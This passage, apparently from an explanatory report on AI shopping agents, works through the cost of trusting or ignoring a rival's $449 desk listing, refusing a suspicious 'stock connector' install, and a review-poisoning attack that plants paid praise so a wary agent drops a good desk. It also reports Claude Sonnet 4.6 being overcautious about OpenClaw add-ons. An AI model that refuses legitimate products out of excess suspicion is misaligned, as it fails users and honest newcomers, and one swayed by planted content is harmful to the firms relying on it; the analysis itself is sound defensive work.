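Take the $449 price again. Matching it costs the desk firm $300 a day if the price is false. If it is genuine, suppose that the firm would lose two of its three daily sales by keeping its own price at $549. The firm buys the desk for $310, so it would earn $239 a day from the remaining sale. By matching the price it would keep all three sales and earn $417. Ignoring a genuine cut therefore costs $178 a day, and the firm should ignore the listing only if the chance that it is false exceeds

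178 ÷ (300 + 178) ≈ 37 per cent

If one listing in 20 is false, a firm that never responded to price cuts would lose an average of $169 a day to avoid an average loss of $15. A check that was always right would be worth up to $15 for each day the decision remains in effect. That easily justifies checking whether the desk is in stock, but not spending an hour of the owner's time every morning.

The agent should be more cautious about the "stock connector" that the rival's shop invites it to install. A malicious program could copy the customer list, whereas the firm would lose only a little convenience by refusing a genuine one, so even a 1 per cent suspicion is reason enough to refuse. A single level of caution would therefore be too strict for prices or too lax for software.

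Excessive caution can also make an agent useless, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about OpenClaw add-ons showed. Under HAE-GEO's grading instructions, an agent loses marks for rejecting every unknown brand and for calling a brand fake when it has only failed to confirm it.

Honest newcomers bear much of this burden. A new desk maker has an unfamiliar name, few independent reviews and mostly its own pages as evidence, so it looks like an invented brand. If agents require several independent sources before they mention a product, established makers gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of their desks.

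Checking sources also takes more work than making those checks necessary. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only a few coordinated pages, while the defender has to check sources for every question. A monitoring agent can reduce its work by checking a claim once, saving the result with the snapshot, and rechecking only when the claim or its evidence changes.

A rival could exploit the agent's suspicion by posting obviously paid praise for a competitor's desk in all five forum threads. An agent that penalised products for suspicious reviews might then drop a good desk from its report. None of these studies tested this attack. To guard against it, the agent should disregard the suspicious praise and judge the desk on the remaining evidence.
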